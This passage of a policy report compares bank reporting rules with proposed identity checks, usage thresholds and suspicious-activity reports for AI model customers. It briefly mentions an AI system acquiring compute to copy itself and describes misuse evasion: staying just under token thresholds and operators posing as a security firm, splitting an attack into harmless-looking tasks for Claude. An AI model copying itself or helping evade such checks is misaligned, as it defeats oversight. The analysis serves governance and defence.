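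That is a sensible place to put a check, because the cloud company may be the only firm that deals with such a customer. But the published descriptions concern developers and suspicious behaviour. They mention no threshold on use and no duty to add up a customer's accounts, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice a customer who bought a very large number of tokens for a finished model. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells cloud computing and could afford screening more easily than small competitors.

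### Resellers, gateways and agents

The way companies sell AI creates the correspondent-banking problem. Most software that uses a language model reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs. A company that makes a legal research tool, for example, might buy tokens from a model provider on one account and use them to serve thousands of lawyers whom it knows but the provider does not.

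API gateways such as OpenRouter add another layer by giving a customer one account and passing requests on to many models. Suppose a gateway has 50,000 customers and spends $2 million a month with one model provider. A customer who spends $100,000 through it on a single problem adds 5 percent to that bill, which looks like ordinary growth. If the customer divides the work among models from four providers, each provider sees a rise of about 1 percent. The gateway can see the whole amount, so it is the natural party to add up the customer's spending.

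Large cloud platforms are in a similar position. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both sell access to Anthropic's models. A customer could buy the same model from Anthropic and from both platforms, and each of the three companies would then have a record of only part of the customer's total use.

The Commerce Department's draft would have required American providers to make their foreign resellers run the same customer checks, and to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that a reseller wasn't complying. The November rule also covers indirect access, including, in TechPowerUp's example, a cloud reseller that trains models for a Chinese firm. A rule on inference could likewise require each seller to count the customers it serves directly and to make its resellers do the same.

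OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs each have an optional field where a business can send a code for the end user, normally a scrambled identifier rather than a name. The provider can then add up one lawyer's use of a legal research tool, for example. The codes don't match across businesses, however, so a person who uses three tools appears as three people. In the stock market, the SEC solves this problem by giving each large trader one number to use with every broker. Giving every AI user such a number would be very intrusive, but limiting it to customers above a high threshold would affect far fewer people.

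Agents make it harder to say who the user is. A platform may run agents for thousands of people from one account, and one person's agent may use accounts at several companies. A workable principle, taken from the banks' rule on cash moved "on behalf of" someone, is to attribute usage to whoever set the task. This requires each service to pass the user's identifier to the next. For example, a user may ask a coding assistant to fix a program, the assistant may call a research tool, and the tool may call a model from another provider. If either the assistant or the tool leaves out the identifier, the last provider sees only the tool.

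An agent might also open an account itself. In 2023, Egan and Heim worried that an AI system might acquire computing power to copy itself, and wanted checks that the customer was a legitimate legal entity. Microsoft's white paper also includes proposals on agent identity, according to KBY Technologies.

### Cost, exclusion and the advantage to large firms

Checking a customer's identity costs roughly the same whether the customer is small or large. At an assumed $2 per check, the cost is 40 percent of the revenue from a customer who spends $5 and 0.04 percent of the revenue from one who spends $5,000. Tracing the owners of a foreign company takes staff time and costs far more. Rapa and Evans expected the 2024 draft to create a complex compliance process that would require money and lead time. A threshold like Egan and Heim's avoids most of this expense because small customers never reach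 it, but the provider then has to link small accounts to one another without having verified any of them.

Document checks also shut people out. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have papers that a foreign company's software doesn't accept, or live in a country that the provider doesn't serve. Some dissidents and journalists have good reasons not to give their passport to an American firm. Letting people use a modest amount of AI without documents would keep most of them from being shut out. It would do less for a researcher in a poor country who has no accepted papers and needs more than that amount to work on a hard problem.

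Fixed costs favour large sellers. A compliance programme that costs $2 million a year is 0.02 percent of revenue for a cloud business with sales of $10 billion and 10 percent for one with sales of $20 million. The 2024 draft would also have required a new provider to file a certification before it opened any foreign customer's account. It offered an exemption to companies with a good programme for deterring abuse, but the criteria included cooperation with law enforcement and public-private projects, which is easier for an established company. Small providers might respond by turning away foreign customers, as some banks have closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and charities because the checks cost more than the business was worth.

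Verification is also weakest against the people who most need watching. A determined attacker can use a stolen passport or pay someone else to open the account, and a front company can truthfully name its owners. A verified name doesn't reveal what the customer intends, either. But it gives investigators a starting point and helps make a ban last, since a provider that doesn't know its customers can close an account and sell to the same person the next day.

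## Setting a reporting threshold

Once a provider can add up what one customer uses, a rule has to set the total that triggers a report. The United States has kept its $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions for more than fifty years, and that history is probably the best evidence of how the effects of a reporting threshold change over time.

### The $10,000 line since 1972

Congress didn't choose the figure. The Bank Secrecy Act asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators, and the Treasury wrote $10,000 into a regulation in 1972. It has never adjusted the sum for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, the 1972 line would have stood at about $72,880 in 2023. In 1972, $10,000 in cash would have paid for two new cars, and today it pays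 for a used one. (Bankers trace the requirement back 80 years, which by their sums makes the original line worth nearly $170,000, as ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported.)

Banks, casinos and other firms filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023, a rise of 62 percent. Inflation probably explains part of the rise, and software that totals a day's deposits better than a human teller explains some more. A $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 filings by 65 percent. A threshold that had kept pace with prices since 1972 would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014, so nearly all reports now cover sums that, adjusted for inflation, would have been too small to report in 1972.

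Estimates of what CTRs cost vary widely. Published estimates from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) work out at about $3.40 a report, while some banks and credit unions told GAO the cost was between $10 and $81. For 20.9 million reports, that is anything from $71 million to $1.7 billion a year. A June 2026 letter from House Republicans, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), put the cost of all Bank Secrecy Act compliance at $59 billion. If CTRs accounted for even a tenth of that, each would cost about $280, far more than any bank's own estimate, so either most of the $59 billion is spent on other things or the figure is too high.

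### Who uses the reports

Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 percent of the 167 million currency transaction reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. When GAO included most of those systems in its count for 2023, it found that agencies had opened fewer than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year. Opening is a rough measure of use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read a report's summary in the search results without opening it.

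The size of a transaction only weakly predicts whether an agency will open the report. Agencies opened 3.4 percent of reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. The type of business that filed the report mattered more. Agencies opened nearly 10 percent of recent reports from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money-transfer shops, but less than 3 percent of those from banks.

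The agencies value the reports. In GAO's survey, 91 percent called CTRs important to their investigations or prosecutions, and 76 percent thought a higher threshold would hurt their work. The IRS reported that the main subject was linked to CTRs in nearly 67 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025. But investigators mostly search the reports for names they already have. Between 2020 and 2022, about 35 IRS cases a year began with a CTR, while firms filed around 18 million CTRs a year, or about half a million for each case. The true yield is higher, because hardly any other agency counts the cases that begin this way. About two thirds of agencies told GAO that they at least occasionally used CTRs to identify the need for a new investigation.

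The reporting threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026. An anti-money-laundering law enacted in January 2021 required the Treasury to review it within a year, but the review was still outstanding in July 2024. FinCEN accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to reduce unused reports, but GAO still lists them as open. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that an increase was possible but was not in FinCEN's pending rule proposal. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would depend on how long a bank had known the customer, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

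### A $200 line on the Mexican border

In March 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas. To fight drug cartels, it ordered money services businesses there to file a CTR for every cash transaction above $200. It used a power to impose extra reporting on a chosen area for up to 180 days at a time. Nearby firms outside those ZIP codes kept the $10,000 threshold, so the order is a rough natural experiment in the effects of a very low threshold.

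One of the covered firms was Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop that had never filed a CTR and whose average transaction was between $300 and $450. The shop expected to file roughly 1,250 reports a month. At FinCEN's estimate of about 24 minutes per report for a small firm without automated filing, that would take 30,000 minutes a month, or 15 to 17 hours a day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The owner also feared losing customers to a competitor five minutes' drive away, outside the covered area. The workload and the loss of customers were a plaintiff's forecasts, but Valuta, a Texas firm, actually filed more than 53 reports a day under the order, according to its complaint as quoted by Reason (2025).

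FinCEN doesn't seem to have published how many reports the order produced or whether any of them led to a case, and neither side gave the San Diego court an estimate of the total cost. We can therefore learn something from the order about the burden of a low reporting threshold, but almost nothing about its benefit.

The businesses sued at once. A federal judge in Texas blocked the order for members of a trade group before it took effect and issued an injunction on 19 May (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*). The San Diego court issued its own injunction two days later. It found that FinCEN had probably exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily, and should have asked for public comment first. In July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld the San Diego injunction because the order was likely a rule that needed public comment (McDermott,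 *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO*, 2026). In the Texas appeal, a judge suggested that the choice of ZIP codes was "random" (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses*, 2025). That court had not ruled by early September 2026, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which represents several of the firms.

Meanwhile, in September 2025, FinCEN raised the reporting threshold to $1,000, which would spare most of the San Diego shop's customers from being reported, but extended the area covered to whole counties (*FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*). By March 2026 the order covered parts of four states, and an Arizona firm sued as well (Orrick's *Money services business challenges FinCEN's southwest border reporting order* (2026)). The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing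 Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 and covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico. It exempts firms that have won injunctions and allows 30 days to file a report, up from 15 in the first order.

A low reporting threshold for AI use would also burden small sellers most, because they have no software to file the reports. If the threshold applied only to some providers, customers could avoid it by switching to a provider it didn't cover, which is far easier than the five-minute drive the shop's customers could make.

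### Do financial thresholds keep up?

Ansari draws three lessons from the fight against money laundering. Identity checks on vast numbers of transactions are workable as long as the law makes clear which firms must do them. Regulators calibrate reporting thresholds and update them over time instead of fixing them in legislation. The system copes with people who move their money elsewhere only because countries coordinate through the Financial Action Task Force and a network of national financial intelligence units.

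The American record supports only half of the claim about thresholds. The Treasury set the cash reporting threshold by regulation, so it could have changed it in any year since 1972 without asking Congress, but it never has. FinCEN considered a higher threshold in 2004 and asked for views again in 2019, but neither effort led to a change. Other thresholds have also stayed the same. A 2020 proposal would have cut the $3,000 threshold for keeping records of money transfers to $250 for some cross-border payments, but FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew it in November 2026 (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026)). The SEC's large-trader thresholds still have their 2011 values. Ansari is describing an international system, and other countries may do better, but most proposals for customer checks on compute start from the American system.

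GAO's audit suggests why the threshold hasn't changed. The agencies that search the reports don't pay for filing them, and most oppose raising the threshold. FinCEN also has no performance goals specific to CTRs, so it can't miss a target that would force it to reconsider. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it collected usage reports at the providers' expense.

### Two drifts in an AI threshold

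Inflation is the main reason more shopkeepers and car buyers cross the cash reporting threshold every year. Drug dealers' takings rise with prices too, so dealers still cross it, but they become harder to find among everyone else.

A reporting threshold set at a fixed number of tokens becomes less useful over time. Better models do more with each token, so a dangerous job needs fewer tokens every year and eventually falls below the threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary customers hand more work to AI, so more of them exceed it. The regulator receives more reports, but the people it wants to find stop appearing in them.

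Suppose a dangerous job takes T tokens and a busy ordinary customer uses U tokens in the same period. If T falls by a factor of g each year and U grows by a factor of h, then after t years

dangerous use / ordinary use = (T / U) / (g · h)^t

Suppose the job takes 20 times as many tokens as the busy customer uses, and both factors are 3. The ratio falls from 20 to about 2.2 after one year and to 0.25 after two. Once it drops below 1, no threshold can flag the attacker without also flagging the busy customer. Raising the threshold spares the busy customer but lets the attacker use more tokens without being reported, and lowering it does the reverse.

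These rates are invented but not extreme. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 73-fold a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a much slower estimate for training, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, and recommends that any training threshold come with a way to update it. Even at that pace, a fixed threshold would allow about 40 times as much effective compute after four years. If the threshold were set in dollars, general inflation of 3 percent a year would hardly matter by comparison.

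### What it costs to stay under the line

A reporting threshold isn't a cap, since anyone may cross it and accept the report. For a customer who wants to avoid a report, though, it works like one, and the log rule gives the price. Someone who wants T tokens but stops at T/k loses

[a + b · log2(T)] − [a + b · log2(T/k)] = b · log2(k)

With the value of b from AISI's illustration, each halving of an attacker's tokens lowers the success rate by about 5.4 percentage points, so cutting them to a tenth lowers it by 18 points and cutting them to a hundredth lowers it by 36. An attacker who would succeed half the time with 650 million tokens would still succeed about 32 percent of the time with 65 million, so a threshold that cut this attacker's tokens by 90 percent would cut the chance of success by only about a third.

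The rule describes averages over many tasks. On any one task, success may come all at once at some point, and an attacker who stops just short of it gets nothing. But neither the attacker nor the regulator knows where that point is.

### Four customers

Suppose the threshold is 100 million output tokens a month on a leading model. At the price of Anthropic's AES run, that many tokens would cost about $10,000, which happens to match the cash-reporting threshold. Four customers, with invented figures, use the model. A software firm has 200 programmers who each use 10 million tokens a month. A mathematician uses 650 million tokens on one conjecture in one month. An attacker wants to use the same number to work on a cipher. An intruder wants to use 50 million to break into a small company's network.

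| Customer | Tokens wanted | Line at 20 million | Line at 100 million | Line at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 2 billion | Report every month | Report every month | Report every month |
| Mathematician | 650 million | Report | Report | No report |
| Cipher attacker | 650 million | Can stay under, losing 27 points | Can stay under, losing 15 points | No report, no loss |
| Network intruder | 50 million | Can stay under, losing 7 points | No report, no loss | No report, no loss |

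The software firm and the mathematician have no reason to hide their usage, so the provider reports both. It reports the firm twelve times a year, though the twelfth report adds nothing to the first. The attacker can read the rule, use 99 million tokens, just under the threshold, and go unreported. The intruder needs far fewer. In AISI's tests, the best models given 50 million tokens had an 80 percent success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours, which is more than enough to get through a small company's defences.

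Lowering the threshold to 20 million makes the attackers give up more, but then any firm with more than two such programmers crosses it. Raising it to a billion keeps the mathematician below it, but the cipher attacker then gives up nothing. A quantity threshold can't identify an attacker from the amount alone, but it still catches careless attackers and makes careful ones settle for a lower chance of success. As with CTRs, it also builds a record that investigators can search later.

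### Comparing designs

| Design | As models improve | As ordinary use grows | Financial counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | Misses more misuse | Reports more harmless customers | The $10,000 cash line |
| Line indexed to ordinary use | Misses more misuse, faster | Number of reports stays steady | Proposed: cash line tied to inflation |
| Tiers | Depends on the lowest tier | Extra customers meet light duties first | Several lines for money services businesses |
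| Line tied to tested capability | Line falls with each stronger model | Harmless customers cross sooner | None close |
| Registration without reports | Depends on the line for registering | More registrations, no flood of reports | SEC large-trader rule |

The usual way to update the cash reporting threshold is to index it. A House bill, H.R. 1799, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation every five years, according to America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade body that supports the bill. AI has no consumer price index, but a regulator could set a threshold that always caught, say, the heaviest one in a thousand accounts. That would hold the number of reports steady, but it would make dangerous jobs harder to detect, because the threshold would rise with ordinary use while the amount of use needed for a dangerous job fell.

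Financial rules already use tiers. A money services business records the details of anyone who buys money orders for $3,000 or more, and must report suspicious transactions from $2,000 and large cash transactions above $10,000. A model provider could likewise keep totals for every customer, verify identity at a middle threshold and report only at a high one. Treasury's idea of weighing how long a bank has known a customer would add a lighter tier for long-standing customers. That would spare the software firm, but also an attacker who worked there or bought an old account.

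Banks may already exempt certain businesses from CTRs, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that this takes more time and carries more legal risk than simply filing. AI providers won't use an exemption for harmless customers unless it is less of a burden than the report it replaces. Thresholds also lead institutions to collect data on transactions well below them. One large bank told GAO that it collects details on the person handing over the cash from $500, a twentieth of the reporting threshold, because small cash transactions can add up to a reportable total.

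A line tied to capability starts from test results. If testers measure a and b for a model on a set of dangerous tasks, and regulators decide that a success rate of s percent calls for scrutiny, the log rule gives the line directly:

threshold in tokens = 2^((s − a) / b)

With AISI's illustrative numbers, a 20 percent limit puts the threshold at about 14 million tokens. If the next model scores 10 points higher at every budget, the threshold falls 3.6-fold, to about 4 million. Customers of a weak model would have a much higher threshold, so the rule would not need to treat every token alike. But 4 million tokens is less than one programmer in the example uses in a month. At that point the amount used is no longer informative, and the regulator would do better to control who gets access to the dangerous capability or what the model will help with. The formula shows when this happens, but it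 requires testing at several budgets, and attackers could use a published threshold to estimate how much they need to buy.

Registration without reporting copies the SEC's approach to large traders. A customer who crosses the line identifies itself, and the provider keeps usage records for the regulator to request. GAO's survey gives some idea of what investigators would lose without reports. If CTRs disappeared, 91 percent of agencies could use bank records instead, but only 51 percent of all agencies could do so with similar efficiency. About 66 percent could use a FinCEN programme that asks banks whether they hold accounts for a named suspect, but only 25 percent could use it as efficiently. So leaving the data with the firms that hold it would slow many investigations. The delay should be smaller in AI, where investigators would have a handful of leading model providers to ask instead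 of thousands of banks, provided those providers keep usage records for years. Some now keep their monitoring logs for only 30 to 90 days.

Registration gives no early warning, but neither does a currency transaction report (CTR), which a bank has up to 15 days to file. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, so it could have ended before a report on that schedule was filed. Investigators use CTRs more often as a database to search than as an alarm. On the financial evidence, registration at a threshold tied to tested capability therefore looks better than an automatic report at any fixed number.

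Any of these thresholds would need frequent updating, and a legal duty to review them is a weak guarantee of that, since the Treasury missed its 2022 review deadline by years. The border threshold is the only American cash threshold that has changed repeatedly. It lapses after 180 days unless FinCEN renews it, and although lawsuits also contributed to the changes, each renewal made FinCEN choose a number again. A compute threshold could expire in the same way. After the appeals court's ruling, however, changing the number at each renewal might require public comment, which can take longer than six months. A yearly expiry, or an explicit power from Congress to change the figure quickly, would be more realistic.

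## Reports based on suspicion

A customer who stays under a usage threshold triggers no report, however odd the rest of their behaviour looks. Banks can still report such customers by filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), which is based on judgement. AI companies already make similar judgements about their users and sometimes call the police, but mostly under rules they write themselves.

### From software alert to filing

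Suppose a florist who normally deposits about $3,000 a week receives $9,500 from each of six strangers and sends nearly all of it abroad the same day. The bank's software checks every account against fixed rules and the account's past activity, and money that arrives and leaves this fast sets off an alert. An analyst reviews the alert first. Most alerts end there because the analyst finds an ordinary explanation, such as the sale of a van or an inheritance. If the analyst can't explain the payments, an investigator opens a case, looks into the senders and may ask the florist what the money was for.

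The bank must then file a SAR if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose and is unusual for that customer. It has 30 days from noticing the facts to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. In urgent cases, it must also telephone the authorities at once. The SAR includes a written account of what happened and why it seemed suspicious.

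The florist never learns of the report, because anyone at the bank who reveals that a SAR exists commits a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The bank can't confirm or deny a report even when a customer sues. Federal law also protects the bank from liability to the customer for filing, so it has little to lose from a mistaken report.

The florist's bank sees only one end of the payments. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets banks that register with FinCEN ask each other about suspected money laundering, though they may not reveal that they have filed a SAR. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025. They mentioned such exchanges in about 65,480 SARs that year, according to FinCEN (2026), up from 48,223 the year before (FinCEN (2025)) but still fewer than 1.5 percent of all SARs.

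### How many reports lead to action

According to FinCEN, firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also using FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025. The two periods share nine months, so the difference probably comes from which filings each count includes.

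Nobody publishes the share of SARs that help to solve a crime. The closest available figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, which surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. That year they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across the whole group, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The banks want lighter rules, and an agency can use a SAR without contacting the bank that filed it, so 4 percent is probably too low.

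The government's figures look much better, partly because they start from cases rather than reports. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, found Bank Secrecy Act filings on the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025. But, as with currency transaction reports (CTRs), investigators often search for names they already have. Only 11.7 percent of the cases began with a filing, and 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). The agency has been opening fewer than 3,000 cases a year, so at most about 310 would have begun with a SAR, or one for every 15,000 SARs.

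CTRs started 9.2 percent of the IRS cases that began with a filing, although firms file more than four times as many CTRs as SARs. A SAR was about 43 times as likely as a CTR to start a case, so judgement does seem to add something that a fixed dollar threshold can't.

FBI figures, which FinCEN also publishes, are consistent with the banks' survey. Across five programmes, from complex fraud to terrorism, 20,132 SARs named FBI subjects, about 0.4 percent of the year's total. This share measures overlap with FBI subjects rather than usefulness, since the FBI may already have known about a subject and other agencies also use SARs.

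### Defensive filing and closed accounts

A bank can face a very large penalty for failing to file a report, but filing a useless one costs it only the paperwork. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had left most of its transaction volume unmonitored for years. No bank seems to have been penalized for filing too many reports.

The bank's choice comes down to a short inequality. If filing costs c, and a missed report would cost the bank F with probability q, it should file whenever

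q · F > c

If a report takes $200 of staff time and the penalty for missing one is $1 million, filing is worth it for the bank whenever the chance of that penalty is above one in 5,000. An investigator who thinks the florist is almost certainly innocent will still file. Bankers call this defensive filing. The economist Előd Takáts modelled it for the International Monetary Fund in 2007 and compared it to crying wolf. In his model, banks report weaker suspicions as fines rise, and the agency reading the reports finds it harder to pick out the strong ones. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

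Banks file some SARs without suspecting anything. Marijuana businesses that are legal under state law have remained illegal under federal law, so FinCEN has told banks to file SARs on all of them. Roughly 80 percent of marijuana SARs are of the type banks file when the customer's trade is their only concern, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). About 13 percent report that the bank has ended its relationship with the customer.

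A bank can also protect itself cheaply by closing an account. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. In a 2017 survey of American charities that work abroad, two thirds reported trouble with their banks and 6 percent had lost an account. None of these figures separates lawful customers from criminals. Secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to do, since customers who don't know why their accounts were closed can't show that the closures were wrong.

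### The base-rate problem

Even a very good detector is usually wrong when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a model provider has N = 10 million customers, of whom D = 100 are dangerous. Its detector flags a share h = 90 percent of the dangerous ones and a share f = 0.1 percent of everyone else. The share of flags that are right is

hD / (hD + f(N − D)) = 90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The same arithmetic applies to the imperfect answer checker in Iyengar's study of repeated sampling. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless customers.

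A flag still raises the chance that a customer is dangerous from one in 100,000 to about one in 112. That justifies a review, but it is a poor reason to close the account, since closing all 10,090 flagged accounts would shut out 10,000 lawful customers to stop 90 dangerous ones. At 20 minutes per account, a first review would take one person nearly two years.

| Procedure (invented figures) | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
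|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all 10 million customers | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Same, then reviewers who keep 90% of right flags and 2% of wrong ones | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Detector on the 10,000 heaviest users only, 50 of them dangerous | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Same, but the detector wrongly flags 2% of heavy users | 45 | 199 | 18% |

The third row is the best argument for combining suspicion with a usage threshold, though the combination misses the 50 dangerous customers who fall below the threshold. The fourth row is a reason for caution, because heavy users include security firms and research groups whose work looks alarming. A detector would probably make more mistakes about them than about people asking for recipes.

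### How model providers act on misuse

OpenAI's published procedure resembles a bank's. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans what users do, using tools such as classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and lists of known harmful material. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, which intrudes further on users' privacy. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI also tries to ban the user's other accounts, and users can appeal.

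The company tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That is a much higher standard than the bank's "reason to suspect", and it concerns physical violence, so a customer trying to break a cipher wouldn't meet it.

OpenAI announced that it had referred more than 200 cases to the authorities between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no figures for earlier quarters, the agencies involved or the arrests that followed. Twice-yearly safety reports should start in early 2027, but OpenAI hasn't promised to include those figures.

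One case it cites involves a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

Governments also request data from OpenAI. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 620 requests for account data without content and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, up from 224 and 75 in the previous six months.

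For other kinds of misuse, providers mostly publish case studies. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) recounts OpenAI's February 2026 report, which described bans on romance scammers and on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. In November 2025, Anthropic published a case closer to the subject of bought capability. A group that it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The operators had posed as a security firm and broken the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Such reports describe methods but omit the total number of suspected cases, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a provider's suspicions are right.

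### The Tumbler Ridge flag

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her young half-brother, and five students and a staff member at a school.

OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account in June 2025 and that staff had reviewed it. They banned it for breaking the usage policy but did not see "credible and imminent planning", which was then the test for telling the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the police released her name. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that about a dozen employees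 had debated whether to alert the authorities.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, which no longer required a user to mention a target, means and timing, and that it would refer the same account today. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

The dispute is about who decided not to alert the Canadian police, and why. Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat and urged the company to alert the police, and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*, NPR). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the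 decision, and denied that public relations played any role.

British Columbia sued in California later that month, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press (2026) reported that OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. No court has yet decided whether the allegation about the overruling is true.

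Under a rule like the one for SARs, the investigators would probably have had to report the account, because the test would have been suspicion rather than imminence. It is much less clear whether a report would have saved anyone. That depends partly on what the police would have done, and partly on how many similar reports they would have received about people who went on to hurt nobody, a number OpenAI hasn't released.

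OpenAI's incentives now look more like a bank's. It faces dozens of lawsuits over one referral it didn't make, while the harm from an unnecessary referral falls mostly on the user. The 200 referrals a quarter may reflect better detection or the start of defensive reporting, and we can't tell which without a baseline or data on outcomes.

### What an AI version would need

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, has already described an AI counterpart to the SAR. Under its scheme, AI companies would verify customers who use dangerous capabilities, build a risk profile of each and report suspicious activity to law enforcement. It says no such scheme exists.

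The hardest part is defining what counts as suspicious. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. A workable threshold seems possible for violence, since a threat is often clear from the user's words. Setting one for attacks on software and ciphers is harder. The HAWK work would have looked like ordinary mathematics. An intruder and a hired tester may ask a model the same questions about the same network, and the conversation can't prove whether the owner has given permission.

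A definition could adapt the bank's test and cover customers who lie about who they are, who hide their use across linked accounts, or whose use has no apparent lawful purpose and doesn't fit what they have told the provider. To apply the last part, the provider must know something about the customer, as the bank knows that the florist sells flowers. If heavy users gave a short statement of purpose when they registered, the provider could compare it with their later use.

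Someone also has to read the reports. One AI reporting duty already works roughly this way, with a clear trigger and a receiver. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, several hundred times the rate of its referrals over violence. The material is illegal in itself, so a reviewer rarely has to guess what the user intends. Even so, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to pick out the urgent reports because many lacked useful detail.

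A local police force couldn't do much with a report about lattice cryptography, so an AI scheme would need a single office to receive reports, as FinCEN does, with cryptographers and biologists on staff or on call. The scheme would also have to be quick. Banks have 30 days to file a report, which is too long when an attack takes 60 hours, so the rule on urgent telephone calls is a better model.

Banks complain that they rarely hear what became of their reports, and they can't improve their detectors without knowing which flags were right. FinCEN could hardly reply to 4.8 million filings a year. An AI office that received a few hundred a quarter could answer every one, if only by marking it useful, useless or still open. If the office also published the total for each category, outsiders could see whether companies were reporting too much or too little. Replying and publishing totals would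 be much harder to start once defensive filing had pushed the number of reports into the millions.

A customer needs a way to contest a mistake without learning about an investigation too early. OpenAI's appeals cover bans, but its published policy mentions no appeal for referrals. A provider could separate the two decisions, letting a customer appeal an account closure immediately to a reviewer outside the team that closed it, while neither confirming nor denying any report. The receiving office could tell people about reports that led nowhere after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless a judge extended the secrecy. The Brazilian defendant's lawyer has a point about missing context, so a provider that hands over a user's messages should include the model's replies.

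The law would have to protect providers from customers' lawsuits over honest reports, as it protects banks. If it also imposed heavy fines for missed reports and no penalty for useless ones, providers would have a strong incentive to report too much, as banks do.

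## Structuring: splitting activity to stay under a threshold

A customer who splits cash transactions to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR) can go to prison even if the money was legally obtained. Any threshold on AI use would also tempt customers to split their use, and opening a second account is easier than driving to a second bank. But a large computation is sometimes harder to split than cash.

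### A crime that needs no dirty money

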